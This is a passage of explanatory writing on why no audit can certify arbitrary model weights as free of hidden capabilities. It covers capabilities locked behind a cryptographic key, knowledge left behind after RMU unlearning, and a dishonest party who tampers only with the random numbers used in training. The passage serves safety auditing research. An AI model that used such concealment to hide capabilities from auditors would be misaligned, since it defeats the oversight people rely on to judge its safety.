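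That stronger proof doesn't cover large language models, but a method that could certify arbitrary weights would have to work on every network, including those the proof covers. It could avoid certifying unsafe models by rejecting everything, but then it would never certify a safe one. The same reasoning applies to a hidden capability, because well-encrypted information looks like random numbers to anyone without the key.

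An honest developer doesn't lock the remains of a deleted skill behind a secret key, and in the experiments on RMU a handful of examples was enough to expose those remains. The theorems don't imply that ordinary training hides capabilities from every possible test, but they don't rule it out. An adversary who downloads a model with a locked capability also can't use that capability without the key. For an honest developer's model, the more pressing danger is knowledge that the edit accidentally left behind and anyone can recover.

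The honest developer can also give an auditor evidence from outside the weights, such as the training data, the unedited model and a record of each step. The record must cover the source of any random numbers, because the dishonest party in the proof for simple networks uses the right data and training program and tampers only with the random numbers.
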